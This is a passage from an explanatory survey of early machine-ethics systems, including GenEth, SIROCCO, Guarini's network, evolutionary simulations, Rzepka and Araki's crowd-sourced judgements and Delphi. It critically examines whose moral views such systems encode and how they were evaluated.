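The Andersons also had to decide how to test such a machine. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed a comparative version of their moral Turing test, in which the evaluator judges which of two agents, one human and one a machine, behaved less morally, rather than guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if the evaluator does not pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. The test does not require a prior definition of ethical behaviour or an explanation of the machine's choices.

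Allen and his co-authors pointed out that people often behave badly, so a machine could match them and still fall far below the standard anyone would want from it. The Andersons agreed, and proposed comparing the machine with a trained ethicist instead of an ordinary person. They also wanted to be able to compare the principles behind both decisions.

This raises the standard, but it also changes who sets it. In the comparative test, the evaluator could be anyone, including a nurse or a patient, and could prefer the machine to the human. In the Andersons' version, a machine succeeds by agreeing with ethicists, so it would score lower for avoiding a mistake they shared.

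Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with their Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists, one of whom was the project's own, 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the dilemmas had also been training cases.

The five ethicists gave the same answer as the system in 123 of 140 responses, or about 88 per cent. The project's ethicist agreed with it every time, and the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven dilemmas. All five agreed with the system on 17 dilemmas, and a majority did on each of the other 11.

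This is better evidence than the 14 answers from MedEthEx because it includes people outside the project. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls slightly, to 95 of 112 responses, or about 85 per cent. When an outside ethicist agrees with the system about a training case, she is accepting a verdict that somebody entered, so only the new cases can show whether the learned rule extends to situations outside its training. Four outsiders are also very few people to represent a profession, and nobody was answering as a patient or driver.

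Anderson and Anderson believed they could improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Clearer wording might remove some misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features the system already uses, and so hide any disagreement about whether those are the right ones.

The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about refusals of treatment. Eight years earlier, the Andersons had chosen biomedical ethics partly because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. In 2014 they replied that a machine was less likely to be used in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. They also held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, treatment refusal, the dilemma they began with, is the least suitable of the four for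 a machine acting alone, though a machine that only gives advice could still report the disagreement to its user.

### Ethicists and the public

The Andersons kept their confidence in ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2018), the journal version of the work, again argued that autonomous systems should be guided by explicit principles determined by a consensus of ethicists. In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson compared ethics to any other academic discipline. He argued that people struggle to see why ethics needs experts because they make ethical decisions every day, but that their intuitions are full of partiality and inconsistency. He also doubted that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, would help much, because it needs a great deal of data and little is available in ethics.

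The comparison with other disciplines is only partly convincing. An ethicist has probably considered more cases than a patient and is more likely to notice when two verdicts conflict. But if a patient values another month of life less than the ethicist would, that is not the kind of mistake that more study would correct.

In the same interview, Susan Leigh Anderson repeated that applied ethicists have expertise that others lack, but she had also come to accept a role for public opinion on new technologies. She credited this to discussions with Edmond Awad, a researcher who had published a paper with both Andersons in 2020 on combining ethical principles with public opinion. Her example was driverless cars. The Andersons had previously held that machines should not act alone where lives were at stake, because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the relevant factors. She now thought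 driverless cars were different because they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. The public resisted them, however, partly because one had killed someone in Arizona.

She suggested asking the public what a car should do when a death may be unavoidable, publishing the results and adopting the majority's view, probably society by society. The majority could revise its policy later, as legislatures revise laws. This would give ordinary people authority over some of the answers, which they lacked in MedEthEx and GenEth. But she wanted to consult them mainly because it might persuade them to accept the cars, and so reduce deaths.

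## Who chooses the cases a machine learns from, and what counts as success?

The Andersons turned ethicists' verdicts into an explicit rule about duties. Other researchers tried to do without one. Bruce McLaren wrote programs that look up how people settled similar cases, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on labelled examples, and Peter Danielson studied agents that evolve by playing games. These methods did not require a complete moral theory, but people still had to choose the cases, the labels or the scores.

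### Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

Casuistry is a branch of applied ethics that uses earlier dilemmas on which people agree to work out what to do in a new one. McLaren's programs do part of this. The first, Truth-Teller, which he developed with Kevin Ashley, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It reports which reasons for or against honesty apply in both cases, which apply more strongly in one, and which apply in only one.

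Suppose a doctor is tempted to tell the patient who refuses treatment that a drug is essential, when it is merely helpful. In a second dilemma, the patient's daughter asks the same doctor whether the illness is serious, and the patient has asked him to keep the diagnosis private. A comparison of these invented cases might look like this:

- In both cases, the listener trusts the doctor, which is a reason to tell the truth.
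- The need for accurate information is a stronger reason in the first case, because the patient has to decide about her own treatment.
- Only in the second case has the doctor promised to keep something private, which is a reason not to tell the whole truth.

A doctor who thought it acceptable to mislead the daughter could see from this that his main excuse would not cover misleading the patient.

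Truth-Teller leaves the conclusion to its user, but people have already decided what can appear in the comparison. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, lists the program's contents as representations of principles and reasons, episodes of truth-telling, important scenarios and rules for comparison. The program cannot find a reason that nobody has entered. It also compares the cases from the point of view of the person deciding whether to speak, so the patient's view of being misled counts only as far as somebody has made it one of the doctor's reasons.

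### SIROCCO and the engineers' review board

McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, deals with professional engineering. Its library consists of cases that the review board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers has decided under the society's code of ethics. The program was meant to help engineers and students analyse new cases, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Someone rewrites the facts of the new case in the Ethics Transcription Language, a restricted language that the program can process.
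2. SIROCCO searches its library, which is in an extended version of the same language, for decided cases with similar facts.
3. It uses the links that the board made between those facts and particular parts of the code.
4. It suggests parts of the code and past cases that may be relevant.

A much later case on the website of the society, NSPE, shows what the board's decisions are like. Engineer A used artificial intelligence to write a report and help draft design documents, and Client W doubted that the design was accurate. The board considered whether it was ethical to use the software for the report, which the engineer had checked thoroughly, and for the design, which the engineer had reviewed only "at a high level", and whether the engineer had to tell the client. None of its three questions was whether users of the finished design should know. The board began its discussion by recalling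 its long record of advocating new technology in engineering. Another body might have started from the risks, and a library of its decisions would have given SIROCCO's users different precedents.

SIROCCO relies on the board for the meaning of the principles as well as for the settling of individual cases. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) distinguished two ways of defining a principle. An intensional definition states what all the examples have in common, such as that a prime number is a whole number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself. An extensional definition points to the examples themselves, which for primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. McLaren thought it difficult, if not impossible, to define ethical principles intensionally with enough precision for a program to deduce answers from them.

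For instance, a computer cannot work out whether a thin crack in a car park is dangerous just from the principle that engineers must protect public safety. But when the board cites that principle in the case of an engineer who ignored a cracked beam, the board connects the principle to a concrete fact. Over many decisions, these connections show how the board understands public safety. This is a sensible way to use experience that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. But if the board had never applied the principle to slow pollution of a river, SIROCCO would have no such connection to offer an engineer with that problem.

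### Who puts the cases into the computer?

Somebody also has to translate the board's prose into the restricted language. One person might write that an engineer knew about a defect and another that she suspected it, and the program could then retrieve different precedents. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to make the descriptions more consistent, and tested whether small variations in a description affected what SIROCCO retrieved. Even if the descriptions were consistent, they could all leave out the same fact.

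This work has become easier to automate. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, describes ProEthica, a system that uses large language models to extract information from professional ethics cases. The models work within a fixed scheme of nine components, so the designers still decide what kinds of facts a case can contain.

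The choice of cases can introduce bias even if every description is accurate. Suppose a hospital built its own version of SIROCCO from the decisions of its ethics committee. The only refusals of treatment in the library would be those that someone had taken to the committee, probably because a doctor was unwilling to accept them. The library would leave out the refusals that doctors simply accepted. A health worker using the system might then conclude that refusals are usually a problem to be solved.

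### How well did SIROCCO do, and why didn't it decide?

McLaren ran an ablation experiment on SIROCCO, comparing the full program with a version that did not use the board's links between principles and facts, to see how much those links contributed. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new problem. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases without using the links.

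This is good evidence that the board's links contain information that the words alone do not. It is also more evidence than many systems of this kind have, since Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the machines in their survey had only an informal evaluation or none. But the experiment measured how well SIROCCO predicted what experts would consider relevant, and SIROCCO did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. If the board's own citations count as the correct answers, the program loses marks for finding a useful precedent that the board overlooked, much as in the Andersons' test.

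McLaren intended SIROCCO to supply the basic information from which a person could work out what an engineer should do and build an argument. He did not have the program answer that question itself because he considered problem solving in ethics too ill-defined for a program to deduce the answer. His later article *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gave two related reasons: ethical principles are too abstract to apply in a formal, deductive way, and philosophers have never agreed on which theory is best.

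The Andersons were not persuaded. They suggested that ethics might be definable enough within a narrow field, and that a decision consistent with earlier ones would be useful to someone who wanted advice. They have a point, because an engineer who receives five precedents that all condemn an action has more or less received a verdict. But McLaren's restraint has a practical advantage, because the engineer can read the precedents, notice that her own case differs in some important way and reject the comparison. She is less likely to do that if she sees only the word "unethical".

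The program could still influence her by leaving out a precedent, since she may never learn that it exists. McLaren also planned to base an ethics tutor on one of his two programs. If such a tutor relied on SIROCCO, the board's past decisions would help shape the judgement of engineers who might one day serve on the board.

### Guarini's neural network

Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, removed the written principles as well. In 2006 he described a neural network that classified cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. The cases differed in motives and consequences. A typical one was "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved."

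The network was a simple recurrent network, which processes a case one phrase at a time and keeps a record of its previous state. In a later version, eight input units receive the numbers that stand for a phrase and pass them to 24 hidden units. Another 24 units copy the state of the hidden units, so the network still has a trace of "Jack kills Jill" when it reaches "many innocents are saved". For the single output unit, 1 means permissible and -1 means impermissible.

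Training fits the network's outputs to the labels people gave the cases. With the usual wiring, this later network has 792 adjustable connections (8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24). None of them stands for a principle such as "killing is worse than allowing someone to die", although the finished network may behave as if it followed one.

The labels therefore determine what the network learns to treat as right. If someone reversed every label, the network should learn just as well, because changing the signs of the connections to the output unit would turn each 1 into -1 and each -1 into 1. A high score on the training cases shows that the network has learned its teacher's verdicts, whatever they are.

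Tolmeijer and colleagues classified Guarini's network as tested against non-experts, and Truth-Teller and SIROCCO as tested against experts. Non-experts are as entitled as anyone to an opinion about killing, but the category is so broad that it could include one researcher's opinions or a survey of thousands, which would give the labels very different kinds of authority.

After training, the network gave plausible answers to various cases it had not seen before. That is an achievement for such a small program, although "plausible" again depends on who is judging. Wallach called the results mixed. He thought a network would probably need top-down principles as well to be truly accurate and to explain its decisions.

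In the medicine case, a health worker accepts a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment and so allows the patient to die. The case seems to fit the network well, except that an input describing only the act, its motive and its consequences cannot record the refusal. With such an input, the network would have to give the same verdict on respecting a patient's decision and on neglecting a patient who wanted help, as long as the motives and consequences were the same.

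### Does a learner need principles?

Guarini wanted to use the network to test a dispute in moral philosophy. Generalists hold that moral reasoning depends on principles. Particularists hold that principles are at best rules of thumb, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another. If a treatment would prolong a patient's life, that is normally a reason to give it. But if the patient is in severe pain and wants to die, a particularist might say that the same fact is a reason to withhold it.

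Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known particularists, had suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without relying on principles. Guarini's network appears to support him, because it learned from cases and could judge new ones although nobody had written a principle into it.

But Guarini thought that learning to classify cases was only part of moral reasoning, because people also revise their classifications. One way they can do this is by comparing contrast cases, which are alike except for one feature. Suppose someone has labelled "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as impermissible and "Jack allows Jill to die; many innocents are saved" as permissible. The cases differ only in whether Jack kills Jill or allows her to die, so the person must either accept that this difference matters, at least here, or change one of the labels. To choose,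 they have to state the difference and ask whether it should matter in other cases too, which involves using something like a principle.

The network can produce different outputs for the two cases, but it cannot check by itself whether its teacher was right to treat them differently. Guarini argued that anyone who builds an agent unable to question and revise its first instruction assumes that the designer is perfect, both morally and as an engineer. A label might express a prejudice, or the numbers representing a phrase might leave out something important, and the network would learn the mistake as readily as anything else.

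A particularist could reply that people can correct the labels and retrain the network. That requires somebody to notice the mistake and have permission to change the training set. Letting the machine revise its own labels would not remove the need for human judgement either, because the machine would need some basis for deciding which labels to give up, just as Powers's machine needed one for deciding which maxims to give up.

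Guarini did not return to a single grand theory. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* continues his argument and considers contributory standards. These state that a feature counts for or against an action without settling the verdict, as Ross's duties do. The paper focuses particularly on standards that are "surveyable", or limited in length and complexity. It uses the networks to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion.

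In later work, Guarini examined the patterns in the network's hidden units and found that it had in effect arranged the cases by similarity. He used contributory standards to interpret this arrangement, as if the network had implicit reasons. This makes a purely particularist reading less convincing. But the network could not state those reasons, and another researcher might have described the same pattern differently. Anyone who used these reasons to defend the machine's decision would be relying partly on Guarini's interpretation.

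### Which agents survive?

Simulated evolution seems to need even less instruction, since nobody labels an action right or wrong. Agents with different habits play a game, the more successful ones leave more copies, and the programmer sees which habits spread. Danielson used such simulations to study morality in *Artificial Morality* (1992) and later work. Wallach described him as one of several researchers studying how social values emerge among artificial life forms. Some game theorists and evolutionary psychologists think cooperation and fairness arose among living things in a similar way.

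The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for such questions. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers in this example are the points the first agent receives.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent always scores higher by defecting. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect they get 1 point each, and if both cooperate they get 3 each.

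Four agents play in pairs. Two cooperators play each other and get 3 points each. A third cooperator plays a defector and gets 0, while the defector gets 5. The programmer then has to decide which agents to copy into the next generation.

- If the programmer copies the agent with the highest score, the defector wins with 5. The next generation consists entirely of defectors.
- If the programmer copies the pair with the highest total, the two cooperators win with 6 points against 5. The next generation consists entirely of cooperators.

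The agents played the same games and received the same points in both versions. Only the selection rule was different.

A change to the payoffs can have the same effect. If the programmer lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, perhaps to represent a fine, the cooperators have the highest individual scores, with 3 points each. If the programmer instead raises the reward to 7, the pair rule no longer favors cooperation. Like the utilitarian's sum, it counts only the total, so the programmer copies the exploiter and its victim, who have 7 points between them, rather than the two cooperators, who have 6.

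Even the length of a game can determine which strategy succeeds. Suppose half of a large population reciprocates, cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever their partner did last. The other half always defects, and every agent meets both kinds equally often. With the original payoffs and two rounds per meeting, reciprocators average 3.5 points a meeting and defectors average 4. With three rounds, reciprocators average 5.5 and defectors 5. If agents reproduce in proportion to their own scores, adding the third round is enough to make reciprocity spread.

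Such simulations are still useful for showing the conditions under which cooperation survives among selfish agents. But a programmer who wants cooperative agents can usually find payoffs and a selection rule that produce them, so the appearance of such agents is weak evidence that evolution has produced morality on its own.

Calling the result good also takes a moral judgement. Two companies that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other. Their customers would prefer them to defect, but the customers are not players and receive no points. A hospital that bred software advisers by copying those that persuaded the most patients to accept treatment would probably end up with advisers that pressed patients hard. If it instead copied those whose patients were most willing to come back, gentler advisers might do better.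 Either way, the hospital chooses how advisers are scored, even if it never writes a rule about persuasion.

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues excludes simulations in which ethics is supposed to emerge without any validation. This was reasonable for a survey of ethical machines, because an agent's survival shows only that it did well by the programmer's measure. Someone still has to check whether people would find its behaviour acceptable.

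### What can an outsider inspect and contest?

A person would need different evidence to object to each of these machines. With SIROCCO, an engineer can read the precedents and the board's reasons, and argue that a precedent does not apply. Someone living near the engineer's building could read them too, if the society publishes them, but would find it much harder to change how the board decides. The program also has no way to give that person's disagreement any weight.

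If the training cases for Guarini's network were public, an outsider could read them and object to a label. It would be hard to show that a particular label caused a particular decision, because every case helps to adjust the same connections. The outsider could still test the trained network with contrast cases. For example, if swapping Jack and Jill changed the verdict, that would be a good reason to distrust the network, even if nobody could find the cause.

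The payoffs of an evolved agent are easier to inspect than either of these. The table has four numbers, and a critic who thinks 5 is too high can rerun the simulation with 2. The agent's behaviour may be much harder to contest, because no board or teacher ever judged its conduct right. A patient who asked why it kept pressing her could learn how it had scored, but there might be no moral reason behind its behaviour for her to dispute.

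## Can a machine take its morality from what most people say?

Even when machines learned from cases, the verdicts still came from a few people, whether ethicists, a review board, or whoever labelled the examples. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005), two computer scientists from Hokkaido University in Japan, wanted to draw on the millions of people who write on the Japanese web. They asked whether it would be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few".

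They argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they learn to speak without studying grammar, and that a household robot could therefore learn what people usually do without general rules from a few philosophers or programmers. They had already tried to build "Mr. Internet", a program with the average personality of Japanese internet users. For example, it would like beer if most of them did.

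The robot they imagined would propose actions to its owner. If the owner said he was cold, it would check whether people usually dislike being cold, look up what they do about it and suggest something it could do. When the owner was out, or only small children were at home, the robot would have to decide alone, with common sense from the web acting as a "safety valve".

This common sense included a measure of how usual something is. The web held about 40.9 times more information on what to do about a cut finger than on what to do when one rules the world. A robot that ignored very rare ideas would be unlikely to try to rule the world, but it might also ignore some admirable ideas, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, because few people act on them.

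Rzepka and Araki admitted that it was imperfect to assume the majority is always right, but kept the assumption for as long as it worked. They thought common errors were mostly harmless, such as not knowing the latest measurement of Mount Everest. Nobody suffers from that error, but people can suffer from a widespread false belief about foreigners or people with a mental illness.

### Counting likes and hates

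To tell good from bad, the program counted how often people wrote that they liked, loved, disliked or hated something. Rzepka and Araki gave this formula:

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) ÷ (liked + 1.3 × loved)

In an invented example, a search for "warm beer" finds 20 uses of "disliked", 10 of "hated", 10 of "liked" and 5 of "loved". The top of the formula is 20 + 13 = 33 and the bottom is 10 + 6.5 = 16.5, so warm beer scores 2. If cold beer had the opposite counts, it would score 0.5. The paper itself reports that Japanese writers prefer their beer cold.

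The formula as printed therefore gives the less popular drink the higher "positiveness". Elsewhere in the paper a low value is a bad sign, so the numerator and denominator are probably swapped. Reversing them gives warm beer 0.5 and cold beer 2.

The weight of 1.3 can also overturn a majority. If a search finds 22 uses of "liked", 10 of "disliked" and 10 of "hated", favourable words lead by 22 to 20. Weighting "hated" by 1.3 raises the unfavourable total to 10 + 13 = 23. There is a case for giving strong feelings more influence, as the Andersons' program Jeremy did. But none of the millions chose 1.3, and the paper gives no reason for that number.

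### From opinions to consequences

Later versions judged an act by what people wrote about its results. Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Machine Moral Development*, showed the procedure with the phrase "stealing money":

1. The program adds five Japanese verb endings that mark a cause or condition, which produces phrases like "because of stealing money".
2. It sends each phrase to a search engine and collects up to 500 short extracts.
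3. It looks in the extracts for words from two lists. One contains expressions of emotion, such as joy, fear and anger. The other contains social consequences, such as praise, awards, reprimands and penalties.
4. It ranks the categories by the number of words it has found.

For stealing money, the program found nine emotional words, and sadness and anger ranked highest. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) described a later version that turned such rankings into verdicts. It used the top category alone if that made up more than half of the words, and otherwise combined it with the next ones. It classified the act as good if more than two-thirds of the resulting categories were positive, bad if more than two-thirds were negative, and ambiguous otherwise. With fewer than three hits, it gave no verdict.

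The list of social consequences came from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of how people's moral reasoning develops. In the first stage, a child judges an act by the punishment that follows it. Komuda and colleagues imagined a child whose parents keep him indoors for a day after he kills his hamster, but for a week after he eats sweets too close to a meal. He may conclude that eating the sweets was worse than killing the hamster.

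The program can make the same mistake. If bloggers often describe nurses who lost their jobs after reporting a hospital's errors, the program will count the words for punishment against reporting errors. Kohlberg thought people could progress from fear of punishment to principles of their own, but Rzepka and Araki acknowledged in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* that the word list reflects only the first steps of that development.

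The "felific calculus" in that title is Bentham's arithmetic of pleasure and pain, and the paper proposed to estimate its values from blogs. A word like "very" before an emotional expression adds half a point, while "a bit" subtracts the same amount. Another program estimates duration, converting "busy for the whole year" to 365.2425 days. In Jeremy, the user had to guess such values, and the user might be a health worker with an interest in the answer. Bloggers have the advantage of having no stake in a particular patient's case, but they know nothing about how long her distress will last.

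### Two-thirds of what?

In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014), Rzepka and Araki summed up the approach they had proposed nine years earlier. The program adopts a judgement when more than two-thirds of users agree, and avoids acting when opinion is more evenly divided. It rates acts such as "to poison a dog" from -5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral).

The more detailed accounts describe a tally based on words rather than a poll of people. The 2013 version applied the two-thirds rule to categories of words. In *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners* (Rzepka and Araki, 2015), the program compared the total numbers of positive and negative words. It ignored exact repetitions within one blog entry, but it would count a person who complained about hospitals in new words every week each time, and would leave out anyone who never wrote about them.

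The words may not express a moral opinion either. If a man writes that he felt relieved after lying to his wife, "relieved" is a positive word, whatever he or anyone else thinks of the lie. Rzepka and Araki assumed that most people judge other people's behaviour correctly, but the program mostly measured how people said they felt after an act, or what happened to them.

The threshold was also a choice. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki tried several, and found that treating acts with 40 to 60 per cent positive words as ambiguous matched human raters slightly better than the original range of one-third to two-thirds, though they did not think the differences significant. But an act with 63 per cent positive words would count as good under the narrower range, while under the wider one it would be ambiguous and the robot would do nothing.

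### Seven raters

According to the 2014 account, the program agreed with people in 77.8 per cent of cases, a figure Rzepka and Araki took from a 2012 conference paper. Their technical report from the same year, *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, describes a similar test, with a best result of 77 per cent. Seven Japanese people, six men and one woman aged 22 to 29, rated 72 acts from -5 to +5. The acts included "stealing something", "having an abortion" and "choose anesthesia". Acts with an average rating above 2.5 counted as good, those below -2.5 as bad, and the rest as ambiguous.

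The 77 per cent was the best result from several settings that Rzepka and Araki compared on the same acts. A version that used a search engine got 55.1 per cent right. The most accurate version used a collection of blogs and only 145 common expressions from a dictionary of emotions. With all 1,677 expressions, its accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent. The researchers had a good reason to shorten the list, because many of the expressions were old or rare. But shortening it nearly doubled the program's apparent accuracy, and they didn't test the best combination of settings on a fresh set of acts.

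The blog version also found usable text for far fewer acts than the search engine did. Komuda and colleagues accepted this in their 2013 paper because the program would be used in conversation, where they thought letting an immoral remark pass was more natural than misjudging an innocent one.

The test also treated seven people as a higher authority than the millions. When the program and the raters disagreed, Rzepka and Araki counted it as the program's error, although the original idea was to trust the crowd. In the 2015 tests, which appear to have used ratings from the same seven people, the program and the raters reached opposite verdicts on acts including "preventing conception". Only one of the seven was a woman, so the group is a poor authority on whether the bloggers were wrong about that.

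The raters approached the task in different ways. Some rated driving a car as moral because it is useful or enjoyable, while others thought of accidents. Some marked eating a pig as ambiguous because they knew that other people object to it, so their ratings reflected society's views more than their own judgement.

Rzepka and Araki wrote in 2014 that Japanese bloggers, who are usually anonymous, seem to state their opinions openly, but that it is difficult to say whether their average opinion represents the whole society. In 2005 they had noted that common sense varies with culture, and that behaviour obvious to Chinese people, such as washing one's face after watching television, can be very rare among Japanese people.

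Rzepka and Araki proposed to check popular opinion against reliable sources, such as highly cited research papers, and to combine searches in several languages. Research could correct a popular myth about a drug's side effects, but it could not show how far a doctor may press a patient who has understood them. Searching in more languages would include more people's opinions, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each language. Rzepka and Araki themselves pointed out that some groups regarded Osama bin Laden as a hero while others wanted him dead.

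### What can the majority settle for a patient?

The 2010 experiments gave different results depending on whose position a phrase described. For "to fire somebody", the most common emotional words expressed fear, joy and excitement, followed closely by relief. For "to be fired", the most common expressed sadness. Komuda and colleagues concluded that a full view of an act needs the perspectives of the person who does it, the person it affects and a spectator.

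The same difference would appear when a health worker considers trying again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. The counts in this table are invented, and the verdicts come from applying the two-thirds rule to words.

| Text the program finds | Positive words | Negative words | Positive share | Verdict on trying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers on persuading a patient | 16 | 4 | 80% | Good |
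| Patients on a doctor who keeps asking | 5 | 15 | 25% | Bad |
| Both together | 21 | 19 | 52.5% | Ambiguous |
| Both, if health workers write four times as much | 69 | 31 | 69% | Good |

Nobody's opinion changes between the last two rows. The health workers simply write more, and that is enough to take the share past two-thirds.

A search for "refusing treatment" would be skewed in another way. When patients refuse treatment and die, their relatives may write about their grief. Patients who refuse and live contentedly at home for a little longer may not think it worth blogging about. The program would then find a lot of sadness after refusals, but very little writing by the patients themselves.

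When the verdict is ambiguous, the robot avoids acting. The designers, not the crowd, chose inaction as the safe option. Here that means leaving the patient alone, which is a reasonable default for a competent adult, but the same rule would leave a delirious patient without help.

Majority opinion could still be useful in this case. If most people who have been patients describe a third attempt at persuasion as harassment, a health worker ought to know that. A vote on a general policy, such as how often staff may raise a refused treatment, would also have some authority, because most voters could expect to be patients one day and subject to it themselves.

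It is much harder to see how a majority could settle whether this patient should give in. Suppose nine in ten people would take the antibiotic that her religion forbids. They would be choosing according to their own beliefs, and they lose nothing if the choice is wrong for her. A right to refuse treatment mainly protects people who make choices most others would not, so a machine that weakened it whenever most people disagreed with the patient would take it away when she needed it.

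### Delphi

Rzepka and Araki blamed most of their program's failures on how poorly it handled context. Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, handled context much better. It is a neural language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text, and it gives a moral judgement on almost any situation a user describes in English. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces some of its answers. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to please your child as bad, and killing a bear to save your child as okay, but it rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

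Delphi learned from pairs of texts, each with a situation and somebody's judgement of it. Talat and colleagues presumed that it used the standard training method, which works like this. For each situation s, the model gives a probability p to the judgement j that a person actually made. Training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

Loss = the sum, over all pairs, of -log p(j given s)

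The penalty is large when the model gave the person's answer a low probability. Suppose ten people judge the same situation, and eight call it rude while two call it fine. The model gets the lowest total penalty by giving "rude" a probability of 0.8 and "fine" a probability of 0.2, so its probabilities still reflect the disagreement. But if it then answers with the more probable judgement, the user reads only "It's rude" and doesn't learn that two of the ten people disagreed.

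Delphi's makers combined five existing collections of moral judgements, all of which took at least some of their situations from the website Reddit. Three took most or all of them from a forum there called "Am I the Asshole?". Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgements. Where the collections recorded who the workers were, most were white and American.

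*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the same critique, adds that workers also assessed whether the model's judgements were plausible. Three workers assessed each one, and agreement between two was enough to decide. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged focusing mainly on English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century. They still described the judgements as diverse, but the critique found no evidence about the workers' ages, genders or backgrounds to support this.

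Some of Delphi's answers were not moral judgements. It called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you are a Mormon and to drinking coffee if you are pregnant, although the first is a religious rule and the second is medical advice. A patient who asked such a machine about refusing treatment might not be able to tell whether its answer was moral, religious or medical.

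### Does an average make an ethics?

The makers of both systems said they were describing morality, not prescribing it. In *Toward a Moral Judgement Algorithm Based on the Experiences of a Crowd*, Rzepka contrasted his approach, which starts from how things are, with the usual attempts to say how they should be. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics. They thought it arbitrary and simplistic to apply philosophers' theories to complicated real situations, and preferred to build up from people's judgements of particular cases. Their website carried the warning "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans."

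Talat and colleagues replied that a machine that calls an act wrong is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They also noted that a description of a population would be expected to include conflicting judgements, but a single standard of conduct cannot include them all. For example, someone who reports that their neighbours disagree about lying must still decide whether to lie.

The defence that a machine only describes what people think would be convincing if its output were "80 per cent of the workers we asked thought this was rude". The defence is weak when the output is "It's rude", and weaker still for Rzepka and Araki's robot, which was supposed to act on the result.

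In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average of many people's guesses came very close to the true figure. Talat and colleagues argued that morality is a different kind of question, because there is no scale on which to check an average of people's moral views.

If there are moral truths, the crowd's average opinion might still come close to them, but only where people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. If everyone at the contest had underestimated the ox's weight, the average would have been too low as well. Talat and colleagues gave the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on local opinion could reproduce. Rzepka and Araki hoped that machines with access to millions of experiences would be less biased than people. That hope is reasonable for individual quirks, but not for prejudices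 that most of the crowd shares.

Opinions also change. Many people once defended slavery, and a machine trained on their judgements would have classified it as acceptable. A programmer can retrain a model on newer text, and a program that searches the live web updates itself to some extent, but either would reflect a new opinion only after enough people held it. The people who first argue for a change are nearly always a minority, and these systems treat minority views as noise or, at best, as a reason to label the matter ambiguous.

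Talat and colleagues described a moral standard derived in this way as "populism without democracy". Rzepka and Araki had called their own method "democracy-depended", but it compares poorly with a real vote. Voters know that they are voting, and they can hear the arguments first, campaign against the result and vote again. The Japanese bloggers were writing about their own lives and did not know that a robot might use their words to decide how to behave. Neither team asked what these people would think if they were better informed, which is a separate proposal.

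Some uses of majority opinion are compatible with this objection. Laws also fix the outcome of a disagreement for a time, and people accept many that they voted against, partly because they know who made them and how to challenge them. Talat and colleagues write that Delphi's judgements belong to no particular person, organisation or company. The workers who supplied the training judgements do not control the new ones, and the model cannot be held responsible for them.

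Talat and colleagues preferred to make machines safe without having them reason about morality, as a seat belt protects a passenger. A hospital could similarly program its machine never to bring up a refused treatment again unless the patient asks. Somebody would still have to choose that rule, but the patient could find out who and complain to them.

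## How did early researchers answer the objection "which ethics?"

People who press the "which ethics?" objection need not dislike any particular machine. Their complaint would apply to Jeremy, MedEthEx and Delphi alike, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. A machine that makes moral decisions must embody some moral view.
2. People disagree about which moral view is right, and so do the experts.
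3. Nobody has the authority to choose a view for everyone the machine affects.
4. Anyone who builds such a machine therefore imposes some people's morality on others.

Bringsjord and his colleagues came closest to denying that the machine must embody a moral view, since their logic could express almost any ethical code, but someone still had to write that code. Most replies therefore concern disagreement or authority.

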